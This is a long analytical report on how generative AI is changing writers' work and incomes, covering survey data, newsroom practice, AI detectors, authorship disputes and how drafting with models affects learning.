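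About 61% of them used AI at least sometimes. In the table, advanced users are those who work with AI every day and use it for at least six kinds of task a week. The fourth column is the share who use AI multiplied by the share of those users who generate text and then edit it.

| Profession | Use AI at least sometimes | Advanced users | Draft with AI, then edit | Expect fewer opportunities within five years |
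|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content marketing writers | 73% | 26% | 52% | 68% |
| Book ghostwriters | 68% | 11% | 37% | 71% |
| Non-fiction authors | 58% | 17% | 37% | 70% |
| Journalists | 44% | 6% | 21% | 77% |

Only 7% of writers who use AI admit to ever publishing a model's draft without significant editing.

The AI users estimated that AI made them 31% more productive on average. People judge their own productivity badly, but if the estimate is right, the same work takes 76% of the time, and eight people can do what ten did before. An employer can use the time saved to publish more, have staff do more research, or employ fewer people. Of all 1,190 respondents, 23% said that managers or clients expected them to produce more in the same time, and the share was 37% among advanced users.

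### Marketing and web content

Marketing departments seem to have chosen to publish more. Allsopp's *69% of Marketers Are Publishing More AI Content Than Last Year* (2026) is based on a survey of 301 people for Ahrefs, which sells marketing software, including an AI platform. The survey may well have attracted AI enthusiasts, so 69% is a poor estimate for marketers in general.

Content marketing writers now use AI in nearly every step of their work. Of those in Bernoff's survey who use it, 66% use it for post ideas, 68% for outlines, 71% for draft text and 86% for titles or headings. The writer still chooses among the ideas, corrects the draft and gets it approved. Ghostwriters and journalists who use AI are much less likely to use it for topic ideas.

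Moving from writing to editing also changes what a freelancer earns. Suppose a copywriter charges $400 for an article that takes eight hours, or $50 an hour. A client then offers $100 to fix a generated draft. If the job takes two hours, the hourly rate is the same, but the copywriter needs four such jobs to earn $400, and has to find, discuss and invoice each one. If the draft is bad enough to take six hours, the rate falls to about $17. A salaried writer isn't paid by the article, but the employer will notice that one person can now edit four articles in the time it took to write one.

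The journalist Brian Merchant has collected accounts of this change for his series *AI Killed My Job*. According to *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry* (Willison, 2025), the instalment on copywriting contains 12 accounts, all from people whose careers AI tools had devastated. One had expected a full career and the chance to give other people jobs, but was instead "relegated to someone who edits AI".

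Merchant's 12 accounts are good evidence that this happens and that it hurts. They can't show how often it happens, because Merchant had asked for stories from people who had lost their jobs to AI. Willison makes this point in an online discussion, *Willison on Merchant's "Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry"*, posted by planckscnst. In the same thread, a full-time copywriter for software companies reports the opposite experience, in which clients generate a text, try to improve it, give up and then commission the whole project at current rates. This account was also volunteered, so it is no more representative than the other 12.

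Copywriters who check generated drafts find errors that a quick read would miss. One told Bernoff that ChatGPT sometimes invents the conclusions of published studies. When the copywriter asks where a statement appears in the study, ChatGPT replies that it isn't there. A medical writer reported having to "meticulously check everything it produces". Clients are least likely to see this part of the job, and therefore least likely to pay for it. A speechwriter in the survey found it demoralising that clients and readers often don't care whether a text is accurate or good, only that it exists.

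### A newsroom where reporters send in notes

Cleveland.com and its newspaper, the *Plain Dealer*, have tried to turn the saving into more reporting. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), from the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how the work goes:

1. A reporter gathers the facts and sends in notes.
2. Joshua Newman, whom the newsroom hired as its "AI rewrite specialist" in January 2026, has an in-house version of ChatGPT turn the notes into an article.
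3. Newman checks the draft, including the quotes.
4. The reporter checks it again before publication.

Newspapers separated reporting from writing long before computers could write. Business Report (2026) compares the Cleveland newsroom's new desk with the old "rewrite desk", where journalists took phone calls from reporters and turned their notes into prose. The newsroom uses the new desk mostly for short, straightforward stories from three suburban counties.

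The editor, Chris Quinn, called these jobs "100 percent reporting" in a column quoted in Convulsions' *AI Didn't Write This*. He also wrote that the change gives each reporter "an extra workday" every week, according to Society of Environmental Journalists' *An Ohio Newspaper Has A New Star Writer. It Isn’t Human*. Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, told CJR that reporters produce as many stories as before and spend the extra day in the field. She gave the example of Hannah Drown, who was covering a plan to assemble farmland for industry in rural Lorain County. Drown now had time to sit at residents' kitchen tables and ask what the land meant to them.

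An earlier experiment in the same newsroom had gone less well. It introduced AI tools, including ones that searched websites automatically and helped with first drafts. These sped up some tasks but produced more stories than anyone expected, so the backlog moved to the next task and reporters ended up typing more than ever.

All the evidence that the rewrite desk works comes from people who run it or work with it. Atassi says that the model is most likely to get quotes wrong and that no such error has reached publication. The claim is plausible where a reporter did the interview and can compare the quote with the notes. The check may be weaker when a reporter forwards a press release or the transcript of a meeting. Those stories carry a second byline, "Advance Local Express Desk", named after the newspaper's corporate parent.

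Quinn says he doesn't want fewer journalists. But if the system saves every reporter one day in five, another owner could use it to cut a fifth of the reporting staff without publishing less. Some journalists want to do their own writing. Quinn complained in his column about a job applicant who withdrew from a reporting fellowship on learning that it included no writing.

### Generated text in other newspapers

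Many newspapers publish AI-generated text without describing how they produce it. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used the detector Pangram to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram classed 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

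The team includes people from the company that makes Pangram, but false positives can explain very little of this. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles that three national newspapers published before December 2022. In a sample of articles, GPTZero, a rival detector, gave the same label to 98% of those Pangram had classed as human and 78% of those it had classed as AI.

Generated text was most common where newspapers have the fewest staff or the most routine material:

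- **Size.** Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 had AI text in 1.7% of articles, and smaller ones in 9.3%.
- **Topic.** Weather reports scored highest, followed by science and technology. Articles about war and crime were among the lowest.
- **Owner.** The rate was over 15% at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media but under 1% at Hearst. Advance, which owns Cleveland.com, had AI text in 81% of its weather reports.

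These figures don't show how many reporters models have replaced. A small newspaper that never had a science reporter may be using a model to publish science articles it would not otherwise have run. In an extreme case, all the articles in an outlet called *Argonaut* turned out to be generated and credited to invented reporters.

Russell and colleagues also checked the facts in 100 articles classed as generated and 100 classed as human. They found at least one made-up or false claim in 41% of the generated articles and 5% of the human ones. Typical errors were invented quotes, wrong statistics and misdated events. The two groups probably came from different sorts of newspaper, though, and a newspaper with hardly any editors will publish more mistakes whoever writes the articles. The comparison therefore doesn't show that using a model would multiply a careful newsroom's errors by eight. But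 many newspapers evidently don't make the checks that Cleveland.com describes, or don't make them well.

Reporters who write their own articles can still print AI-generated text when they quote statements that sources send them. Pangram classed one article in the *Calexico Chronicle* as human-written except for a quote about a grant for greener school grounds. The source had probably sent the quote to the reporter in writing. Interviewing people in person or by phone would avoid this, but it takes time that small newspapers lack.

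### Proofreading, line editing and developmental editing

The word "editing" covers quite different jobs. A proofreader makes the last pass for spelling, punctuation and layout. A line editor revises sentences for clarity, rhythm and tone. A developmental editor reads the whole manuscript and tells the author what is missing or misplaced, and whether the plot or argument works.

Proofreading is the most exposed of these to automation, because its rules are mostly explicit and a model can apply them to a whole book in minutes. Line editing is harder to hand over to a model if the author's voice matters. A model can make any paragraph smoother, but one copy editor in Bernoff's survey complained that the results sound "so similar and soulless". A client who wants plain, correct web copy may not mind.

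Developmental editing depends on judging what a writer wants a book to do and who might buy it. Writers have started asking models for this kind of advice too. Of the professionals in the survey who use AI, 51% have it look for flaws and inconsistencies in their work, and 46% have it argue against them to expose weaknesses. Before AI, some of them would have paid an editor for that, and others would have asked a friend or nobody.

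A third of copy editors in the survey use AI at least sometimes, the lowest share of any profession Bernoff lists. Among content editors, whose work usually includes planning and commissioning, 61% do. Avoiding AI won't protect copy editors if their clients use it. Gina Chua, who studies journalism and AI at the City University of New York, told CJR that AI is better at editing than at writing.

Some editors now earn money by repairing AI-generated text. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (2026) summarises figures that three freelance marketplaces gave the *Guardian*. Freelancer.com's listings for correcting AI output rose by 87% between August 2025 and June 2026 and totalled 10,760 worldwide. Upwork reported a 70% rise in such jobs over a year, and searches for "AI cleanup" on Fiverr grew more than twentyfold between 2023 and 2026.

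Repair work is growing fast, but there is still little of it. Graphic design and video editing were the most common categories on Freelancer.com, ahead of proofreading and content writing, so the latter two can make up at most half of the listings, or about 5,400 jobs worldwide in most of a year. The number also depends on clients using phrases such as "AI error" in their listings, which few would have done before the phrases became familiar. Repair work has therefore probably replaced at most a small part of the writing jobs that freelancers have lost.

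The work of fixing AI output also may not go to the people who lost jobs to AI. In *Desperate Companies Now Hiring Humans to Fix What AI Botched*, Al-Sibai describes the clients as companies that dismissed their staff and now need people again. But Matt Barrie, who runs Freelancer.com, says they are often small companies and entrepreneurs who made a first version with AI and then hit problems they couldn't solve. Many of these clients may never have employed a writer.

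Freelancers and clients disagree mainly about how long fixing generated work takes. One client offered the illustrator Todd Van Linda about $500 to fix 13 to 15 generated pictures for a children's book, expecting each to take 15 minutes. That would have paid about $140 an hour, more than twice his usual $65. But at his usual rate, $500 covers only about half an hour per picture, and he turned the job down.

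Editors and clients are likely to disagree about how much work a generated draft needs. These drafts rarely contain spelling mistakes, and their faults are more often invented facts, repetition and vagueness. A client who orders a proofread may need a fact-checker or a new article, and the editor finds this out after quoting a price. Editors who charge by the hour, or ask to see the draft before quoting, are better protected than those who charge by the word.

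No one knows how long the work of making generated text sound human will last. Kym Dunbar, an Australian writer and editor, expects much of it to disappear within five to ten years as models improve.

### Ghostwriting

A ghostwriter starts by interviewing the client, often for many hours. The client may be an executive with strong opinions and good stories who has never written them down. The ghostwriter asks for details, notices when an answer is evasive and decides what belongs in the book. The ghostwriter then writes the book in the client's voice, making the jokes the client would make and avoiding words they would never use. Ghostwriters usually promise to keep their part in the book secret, so they may not be able to show their best work to the next client.

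Ghostwriters now use models in the middle of this process. One ghostwriter in Bernoff's survey, who uses AI every day, uploads more than ten hours of interview transcripts at a time. AI then helps draft an outline and match the client's "natural voice and tone". The ghostwriter still conducts the interviews. Among ghostwriters who use AI, 77% use it for search, the most common use, and 54% generate text that they then edit.

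The fine-tuned models in the MFA experiment needed an author's published books. A ghostwriting client who is a first-time author has none. Recorded conversation is a poor substitute because people speak more loosely than they want to write, so someone still has to decide how the client should sound on the page.

Uploading transcripts also risks breaching confidentiality, because an interview may contain remarks about colleagues, lawsuits or family that the client never intends to publish. Bernoff warns that inexperienced users can leak confidential material into the data that companies use to train their models. A ghostwriter who has promised secrecy should get the client's permission and check what the software company does with the files before uploading them.

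Ghostwriting books can pay very well. Publishers Weekly reports on a survey of 269 ghostwriters by the American Society of Journalists and Authors and Gotham Ghostwriters. A quarter had charged at least $100,000 for their latest non-fiction manuscript, and a third earned more than $100,000 a year from ghostwriting books. Half had charged between $10,000 and $20,000 for their latest proposal, the document an author uses to sell a non-fiction book to a publisher before writing it.

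AI seems more likely to replace ghostwriters on book proposals than on manuscripts. Proposals are short and follow a standard pattern, and the client already knows the subject. One ghostwriter told Bernoff that clients can use AI to produce them "without spending $10K for a writer". A client who pays $100,000 for a manuscript is also paying to save time. With a chatbot, they would save most of the fee but spend weeks answering questions, sorting material and reading drafts, with nobody to point out dull chapters. Some will accept that, especially people who could not afford a ghostwriter anyway.

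Prominent people are already using generated text in shorter pieces. Russell and colleagues ran an AI detector on opinion articles in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, and on all articles from the same newspapers in the summer of 2025. It flagged AI text in 4.6% of the opinion pieces and 0.7% of the comparison articles. Most of the writers it flagged were occasional contributors, and politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates. The rate for experienced columnists was below 0.5%.

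Politicians and executives are the traditional clients of speechwriters and ghostwriters. The detector can't tell whether a senator has replaced a speechwriter with a model or the speechwriter has started using one, though the two cases affect the speechwriter's income very differently. In Bernoff's survey, 80% of speechwriters expected opportunities for writers to shrink, the highest share of any profession he lists.

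### What writers say has happened to their incomes

Bernoff asked 806 freelancers and people in small agencies how AI had affected their income. 40% said it had reduced their income, and 7% said it had raised it. He breaks the answers down by how much people use AI, not by profession, so his results don't show whether ghostwriters did better than copywriters.

| Use of AI | Income fell | No change | Income rose |
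|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced (daily, six or more kinds of task a week) | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Basic (three to five kinds of task a week) | 36% | 56% | 8% |
| Occasional | 42% | 52% | 6% |
| Rare or none | 44% | 54% | 1% |

Even among the heaviest users, more people lost income than gained it. The report gives more prominence to the gap in median income between advanced users ($120,100) and non-users ($73,400), and advises writers to use AI more. But in his newsletter *AI writer survey results; analyzing royalties; neuroscientific sneakers* (2025), Bernoff himself thinks it more likely that the best-paid writers take up AI than that AI raises their pay. The groups also contain different mixes of professions. Journalists and copy editors are rare among advanced users, while content marketing and technical writers are common.

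In Clementine Collett's survey of British novelists, 39% said that generative AI had already reduced their income, according to the University of Cambridge. Some of the lost income had come from side work such as copywriting. Some novelists had found books on Amazon under their names that they hadn't written, and others suspected that generated reviews were lowering their novels' ratings. Nine in ten respondents were with traditional publishers, but the university's account omits how Collett recruited them.

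The Society of Authors, a British union, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors in January 2024. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators had lost work to AI. Just under 800 people replied, so at most about 6% of members took part. A later report by British trade bodies, described in Publishers Weekly, states that 43% of literary translators and 37% of illustrators had lower earnings because of AI. It also repeats the 36% and 26%, so all four figures probably come from the 2024 survey.

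People angry about AI have more reason to answer such surveys, which would exaggerate the losses, but the surveys would also miss the worst losses because people who have given up writing are unlikely to receive them. Respondents also have to guess why they lost work. The 39% and 40% are best read as the shares of the writers surveyed who believe AI has cost them money.

A repeat of Bernoff's survey could at least show the direction of change. Gotham Ghostwriters is inviting writers to take part in a second edition and promises results in early 2027, according to the survey's web page, *AI and the Writing Profession*.

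### Jobs in publishing and film

Employment figures don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey. Politano (2026) calculates in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that American written publishing lost more than 70,000 jobs in the four years to September 2026. Creative industries as a whole lost more than 200,000, about 50,000 of them in the final year of that period.

Politano notes that newspapers and magazines had been cutting jobs for decades because of earlier technology, and that some of the recent losses continue that trend. If publishing had been losing 10,000 jobs a year before ChatGPT, for example, 40,000 of the 70,000 would probably have gone anyway. AI could then account for at most the other 30,000, and some of those may have had other causes too.

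Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every digital part of the arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. This is a difference-in-differences argument, and in-person entertainment is a doubtful comparison group. Four years earlier, concerts and theatres were still recovering from the pandemic, so they had room to grow for reasons unrelated to AI. Social media creators were also taking audiences from publishers and broadcasters, as he points out, and they would have done so without language models.

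Industry employment totals are also an imprecise measure of writers' employment. They include publishers' staff who sell advertising, run the website and handle the accounts. The totals leave out freelancers and writers in the marketing department of a bank or a hospital, where much of the change in drafting has taken place.

Bernoff asked people in companies and larger agencies whether their organisation had laid off writers because it expected AI to make the rest more productive. 10% said yes, and 17% didn't know. This suggests that employers were still rarely replacing salaried writers directly in 2025, but Bernoff asked only people who had jobs. Employers can also shrink a department without layoffs by not replacing people who leave.

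Unlike most writers, screenwriters have negotiated rules about who gets paid when a model writes the draft. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the studios, which ran until May 2026, stated that AI can't count as a writer. A studio could not require writers to use AI, and it had to tell them if it gave them AI-generated material. It also could not pay a writer less for reworking an AI-generated script by treating the script as existing source material. Copywriters have no such protection when a client brings a chatbot's draft and offers only an editing fee.

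The contract protected a writer's pay and credit on a project but could not require a studio to start one. By Politano's count, the American film and television industry has lost more than 100,000 jobs of all kinds in four years, nearly a third of its total.

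## Whether readers and publishers will pay for human authorship

Screenwriters have a contract under which AI can't count as a writer. Most other writers have to hope that buyers will choose a person's work even when a model's is just as good. Human authorship can raise a writer's pay only if buyers care who wrote a text, can find out, and spend accordingly.

### The same text under two labels

Researchers test whether readers care about human authorship by giving everyone the same text and telling some that a person wrote it and others that AI did. Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans ran 16 such experiments with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. They tried telling the story from a different perspective, making the AI seem more human, and presenting the work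 as a collaboration. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty for writing labeled as AI-generated, so a writer who admits to some help from a model may lose about as much goodwill as one who generated everything.

Four other experiments varied the label in different settings:

- Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the rest knew it was ChatGPT's. Midway through, the researchers asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to read the ending. A randomly drawn price would decide who got it, so readers had no reason to misstate their offers.
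- Manewitsch and Kalb, in *Explaining Consumer Preferences for AI- and Human-Authored Books*, showed 1,101 American book buyers a page from an imitation online bookshop, with a cover, a blurb and either a human or an AI author. Nobody read the book or spent any money.
- Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had 254 people read one of two 200-word stories by Claude. The label named an American writer, named Claude or was missing.
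- Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market for simple computer games. Some came from people directing an AI coding agent and some from AI alone. Buyers spent real money, and only some of them knew who had designed each game.

| Experiment | What people judged | Effect of the AI label on ratings | Effect on payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Ross | Poems and stories | −6.2% on average | – |
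| Abel and Johnson | First half of a story | −0.28 standard deviations | Offers about 1% apart (real money) |
| Manewitsch and Kalb | Bookshop page | Expected quality 4.03 instead of 5.19 out of 7 | $14.13 instead of $19.76 (hypothetical) |
| Todasco and Cesare | 200-word story | 4.52 instead of 4.72 out of 7 | – |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Computer games | – | AI games' price lead 6.0 cents instead of 6.8 (real money) |

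The ratings penalty is real but usually small. Todasco and Cesare's 4% gap could easily be due to chance in a sample of that size, but it is close to the average from the 16 larger experiments.

The label had a much stronger effect on how much work people thought the writing took. Todasco and Cesare's readers guessed that a story took 148 minutes to write when it was credited to a human and six minutes when it was credited to Claude. Readers who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more, even when they knew that AI had written it. Manewitsch and Kalb also found that human and AI books differed most in perceived effort.

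### What people say and what they pay

In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by people. Similarly, buyers in an imaginary bookshop offered 28% less for an AI author's book.

The difference nearly disappeared when people's own money was at stake. About 37% of Abel and Johnson's readers said they would pay more for human writing, most often because they find it more meaningful or care about writers' livelihoods. These readers rated the story half a standard deviation lower when it carried the AI label, but offered about the same amount for the ending. Conlon and Schwardmann tested the concern for livelihoods directly and found that telling some buyers their payment would go to the game's human designer made no difference.

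The label could have reduced offers by a tenth without Abel and Johnson's experiment detecting it. The average offer was about 18 cents, and a rough calculation from the published figures puts the margin of error at about 2 cents either way. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered about 5 cents more, so a fall of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings would predict a drop of only 1.3 cents. That is within the margin of error, so the readers' opinions and their offers may be consistent.

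Readers who are halfway through a story also want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it. People usually buy a book before they start reading it, as in the imaginary bookshop, where they could judge only by the cover, the blurb and the author. The game buyers could not choose something made entirely by people, because the human designers used an AI agent too.

Many people don't notice labels. Manewitsch and Kalb excluded 232 of their 1,500 participants for failing a check on the authorship information, and 43 of Todasco and Cesare's 300 couldn't correctly recall who the label named. In a real shop, these people would buy as if there were no label.

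On this evidence, a typical reader would probably pay a little more for an unknown person's work than for a model's, but far less than the 28% premium people claim they would pay. A minority with strong feelings might pay much more, and a writer can earn a living from such readers if there are enough of them and they can find the right books.

### How detectors work and how often they are wrong

Most readers can't reliably recognise generated text, so publishers have turned to AI detectors. Some measure how predictable a text is by using a language model to calculate how probable each word was, given the words before it. Generated text tends to be more predictable because models mostly choose likely words, but plain or formulaic human writing can be predictable too.

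Developers train other detectors, including Pangram, to distinguish texts written by people from similar texts written by models. The software then scores each passage of a new manuscript and reports how much of it looks generated. Both methods measure only how closely a text resembles machine writing, so neither can prove that a machine wrote it.

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' MFA contest, the AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. It wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the older opinion articles that Russell and colleagues studied.

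Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can produce a substantial share of false accusations. Suppose publishers scan 10,000 manuscripts, 100 of them generated by a language model. The detector wrongly flags about 10 of the 9,900 human-written manuscripts. If the generated manuscripts came from ordinary prompting, it also flags 97 of them, and about one accusation in 11 is false. If they came from fine-tuned models, it flags only three of them, and 10 of the 13 accusations are false. A flag is therefore weaker evidence when more generated manuscripts escape detection. A publisher that treats a single flagged passage in a novel as proof will make even more false accusations.

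### Suspicion in book reviews

Readers also allege AI authorship without using detection software. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (September 2026), Victor Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and used a model to score how strongly each review alleged AI authorship. The model flagged 38 reviews, or 4.4%. The flagged share was 35% for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the other seven categories.

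At least two of the accusations were certainly false, because they concerned books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Of the 36 flagged reviews that Dibia could classify by type of evidence, seven gave none. Reviewers seem to be starting to use "AI-generated" as a general insult for dull writing, and they apply it more readily to books on some subjects than others. Among reviews that strongly complained of shallow content, 13% of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4% of those for books about history, gardening or self-help.

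The more convincing accusations of AI use relied on evidence other than prose style. Reviewers of gardening books pointed to authors who didn't seem to exist and photographs of the wrong plants.

Suspicion of AI authorship had no visible effect on sales. The 20 accused books had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, slightly better than the 7.0 for books with no accusations. One self-published guide to making money with ChatGPT kept a 4.1-star average although half of the critical reviews collected for it alleged AI authorship. But a book that lost its readers because of such reviews would have dropped off the lists and out of the study. The study therefore shows that a book can sell well despite suspicion, but provides little evidence of how often suspicion ruins a book's sales.

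### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. It received positive early reviews and thousands of ratings on Goodreads. Hachette released it in Britain that November and planned an American edition for spring 2026. The Washington Times (2026) puts its British sales at 1,800 print copies. Meanwhile, many readers had begun to point out what they took for signs of AI use.

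Max Spero, who founded Pangram, ran a scan that classed 78% of *Shy Girl* as AI-generated. The *New York Times* used several detectors and found gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and too many groups of three, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books*. Hachette cancelled the American edition in March 2026, a day after the newspaper presented its evidence. It also discontinued the British edition.

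Ballard denies using AI. She told the newspaper that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version used it without her knowledge, and that she couldn't explain exactly how because she planned to take legal action. A detector can't show whether she or the editor used AI. If her account is true and the 78% figure is roughly right, the editor must have rewritten most of the novel, and a dated draft from before the edit would be strong evidence for her account.

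The researcher Rachel Noorda sees Hachette's decision more as a response to the market than as a matter of principle, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI discourse rages, publishing has more questions than answers* (2026). The consultant Thad McIlroy suspects that someone at Hachette knew about the online debate, since publishers buy self-published books largely because people are talking about them. If he is right, Hachette was willing to tolerate readers' complaints but not a story in the *New York Times*.

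### Authors who cannot prove that they wrote their books

Three later cases involved much less public evidence. Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in chemistry, had a two-book deal reported at $2.4 million after 14 bidders competed for his first crime novel. In July 2026 his agents withdrew the manuscript, saying they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) points out that nobody said a machine had written the novel. Falade offered time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages, but his agents indicated that parts of his account had changed.

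In November, an agent withdrew Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, after a British publisher scanned it with Pangram, an AI detector. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software, says that publishers in Germany, the Netherlands and Italy had made offers and that these deals are reportedly being cancelled. Mertens says she wrote the book herself and has 11 drafts. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026) adds that she has handwritten notes and research.

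The Canadian publisher Boréal dropped the prizewinning novelist Thélyson Orélien over AI-related markers in the metadata of files. It admitted that it couldn't establish how he had used AI and that there might never be a definitive answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026). Metadata can show that a file passed through some software, but a spelling check and a generated chapter might leave similar marks. The German publisher Rowohlt later cancelled its edition, citing undisclosed use of generative AI.

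None of these authors is known to be innocent. But detectors are checking thousands of manuscripts, so some innocent authors will be accused, and they will have little evidence to offer beyond the kinds of records Falade and Mertens produced.

These cases also show that publishers treat human authorship as a condition of the sale. They gave up books they had been eager to buy, although the text had not changed. Readers in the experiments, by contrast, paid at most slightly less for a text they believed was AI-generated.

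One reason for publishers to prefer human authors is fear of scandal. Another is copyright, which would matter even if readers didn't care who wrote the book. SmarterArticles notes that US law doesn't protect machine-generated material that lacks sufficient human authorship. A publisher that pays $2.4 million for a generated novel might therefore be unable to stop others from copying it.

### Contracts, disclosure and certificates

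Publishers, retailers and authors' organisations have several ways of establishing who wrote a book. All of them depend heavily on the author's honesty.

| Remedy | How someone checks it | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Editors ask questions or run a detector | Say nothing, or hire an editor who uses AI |
| Disclosure rule | The author's own statement | Say nothing |
| Human Authored certificate | The author's signed declaration | Sign a false one |
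| Draft history | Dated files, notes and messages | Retype generated text in stages, or generate the early drafts too |

Most publishing contracts prohibit AI-generated content, according to The Washington Times. Hachette requires original work and asks authors to disclose any use of AI. Penguin Random House also requires "original" work, but because that word is so vague, it trains its editors to discuss limits on AI with authors.

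A contract clause banning AI binds only the people who sign it, and it can be enforced only if someone notices a breach. The publisher Tor's contracts with the author Ilona Andrews and with a cover supplier both banned AI, but the cover still contained generated art. Two artists spotted it and commented on Instagram, according to Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026). Andrews now plans to request the project files for all commissioned art. The equivalent for a novel is its draft history, which is easier to fake because it is only text.

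Amazon asks authors about their use of AI but doesn't tell buyers the answer. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that Coral Hart, who now claims 370 AI-written novels, advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI. Cawley's *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* (2026) reports that half of adults would publish such work without disclosing it, although they think other people should disclose it.

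Writers have a financial incentive to hide their use of AI, and a larger premium for human authorship gives more of them a reason to do so. Suppose a novel would lose all its earnings if its author were caught hiding AI use. If admitting it would cut earnings by 5%, hiding it pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 5%. If admitting it would cut earnings by 30%, hiding it pays as long as the chance is below 30%.

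The Authors Guild, the main organisation of American authors, launched the Human Authored certificate in 2025 to help authors stand out in what it calls an "increasingly AI-saturated market", as quoted by Manewitsch and Kalb. An author declares that a person wrote the book and can then print a trademarked logo on it. The Guild can take action against someone who misuses the logo, but it has no better way of detecting misuse than publishers do. The label is still useful to honest authors, because lying in a signed declaration is riskier than saying nothing. Its value will depend on whether the public catches certified authors cheating.

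### Who would earn the premium

Well-known novelists depend least on a general preference for human authorship, because their readers want their books in particular. Readers in Abel and Johnson's study offered no more when they believed that the acclaimed author Jason Brown had written the story, but probably few of them were fans of his work. Well-known novelists are also more believable when they claim human authorship, because they have long records from before LLMs and a lot to lose.

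Unknown authors need the premium for human authorship more than established ones do, and they have more trouble proving that they wrote their own work. Falade and Mertens were both selling first novels. The Week reports that the novelist Lincoln Michel expects publishers to filter out generated manuscripts partly by "leaning even more on connections". If they do, a stronger preference for human writing could make it harder for new human writers to get published.

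Readers don't know about the ghostwriter or copywriter behind a text, so these writers can charge a premium for being human only if their clients want a human writer. The labelling experiments recruited readers and players, so they don't show what clients would pay. A shop owner who needs product descriptions has little reason to care whether a person writes them, because the shop's customers don't ask. A company that wants to own the copyright in a manual has more reason to hire a person, because copyright can depend on human authorship.

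Ghostwriters' clients who publish under their own names have the most to lose if readers suspect AI wrote their books. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* quotes a reader who complained that a famous gardening author's handbook "doesn't read like her at all", and other readers suspected AI. Whoever wrote the book, a public figure might reasonably pay a ghostwriter to avoid such a review. But the client then has to trust the ghostwriter, as a publisher trusts an author. Many ghostwriters now draft with AI, so a client who wants a person to write every sentence should put that in the contract and ask to see the drafts.

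## How writers learn their craft when a model writes the first draft

Clients who pay for judgment and readers who want a human author depend on new people learning to write. Beginners have mostly learned by writing drafts, often bad ones, for an editor to correct. If a model writes the first draft, they get less of this practice. A writer consulted by the makers of the story-writing tool *Fabula* said of some writing skills that "you only get better by doing it".

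### A text now and judgment later

Fourie, who is concerned with academic writing, argues that writing produces two things: the text an author finishes now and the judgment the same author will have next year. A model can improve the first and reduce the second. His equation for next period's judgment is

J(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × J(t) + L(g(d_R), r(d), v(d), f(d); J(t))

- **J(t)** is the author's judgment now. Fourie would measure it by how well the author handles new problems without the tool and after a delay.
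- **δ** is the share of that judgment that fades each period through disuse.
- **g** is the author's own work of turning a vague idea into words. It shrinks as d_R rises, which is the share of this first attempt that the author leaves to a model.
- **r, v and f** are revising, checking claims against sources, and getting feedback from others. They depend on d, which combines d_R with d_L, the share of ordinary sentence-writing left to the model.
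- **L** is the judgment that these four activities add. It also depends on J(t), because the same practice may teach a beginner and an expert different amounts.

Suppose a writer's judgment could be scored, and it starts the year at 100 points. Over the year, a tenth of it fades and practice adds 15 points, 8 of them from first attempts to put problems into words. The writer ends the year at 105. If a model makes all the first attempts and nothing replaces that practice, the writer ends at 97, even if using the model improved every text they published that year.

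Delegating sentence-writing to a model has different effects from delegating the first attempt. An author who writes a rough account and then has a model fix the English delegates much of the sentence-writing but none of the first attempt, so g need not fall. An author who asks for a draft before forming a view delegates both. A model that criticises the author's own attempt may even improve the author's judgment, by increasing revision and feedback.

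Fourie values each piece of writing at its quality today plus ω times the author's later judgment. An editor assessing one submission may set ω near zero, but a university shouldn't. Most clients are in the editor's position. Someone who buys a single article gains nothing from what the writer learned by drafting it and has no reason to pay extra for a slower method that teaches the writer more.

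### Starting from someone else's draft

Fourie also predicts that writers who read a generated draft first will drift towards its framing, for two reasons. One is that they judge every alternative partly by how closely it resembles that draft. Suppose a writer's own explanation deserves 7 out of 10 and the model's more familiar one deserves 6. If familiarity with the draft adds 1.5 points to anything like it, the writer will rate the model's explanation 7.5 and choose it over the better one.

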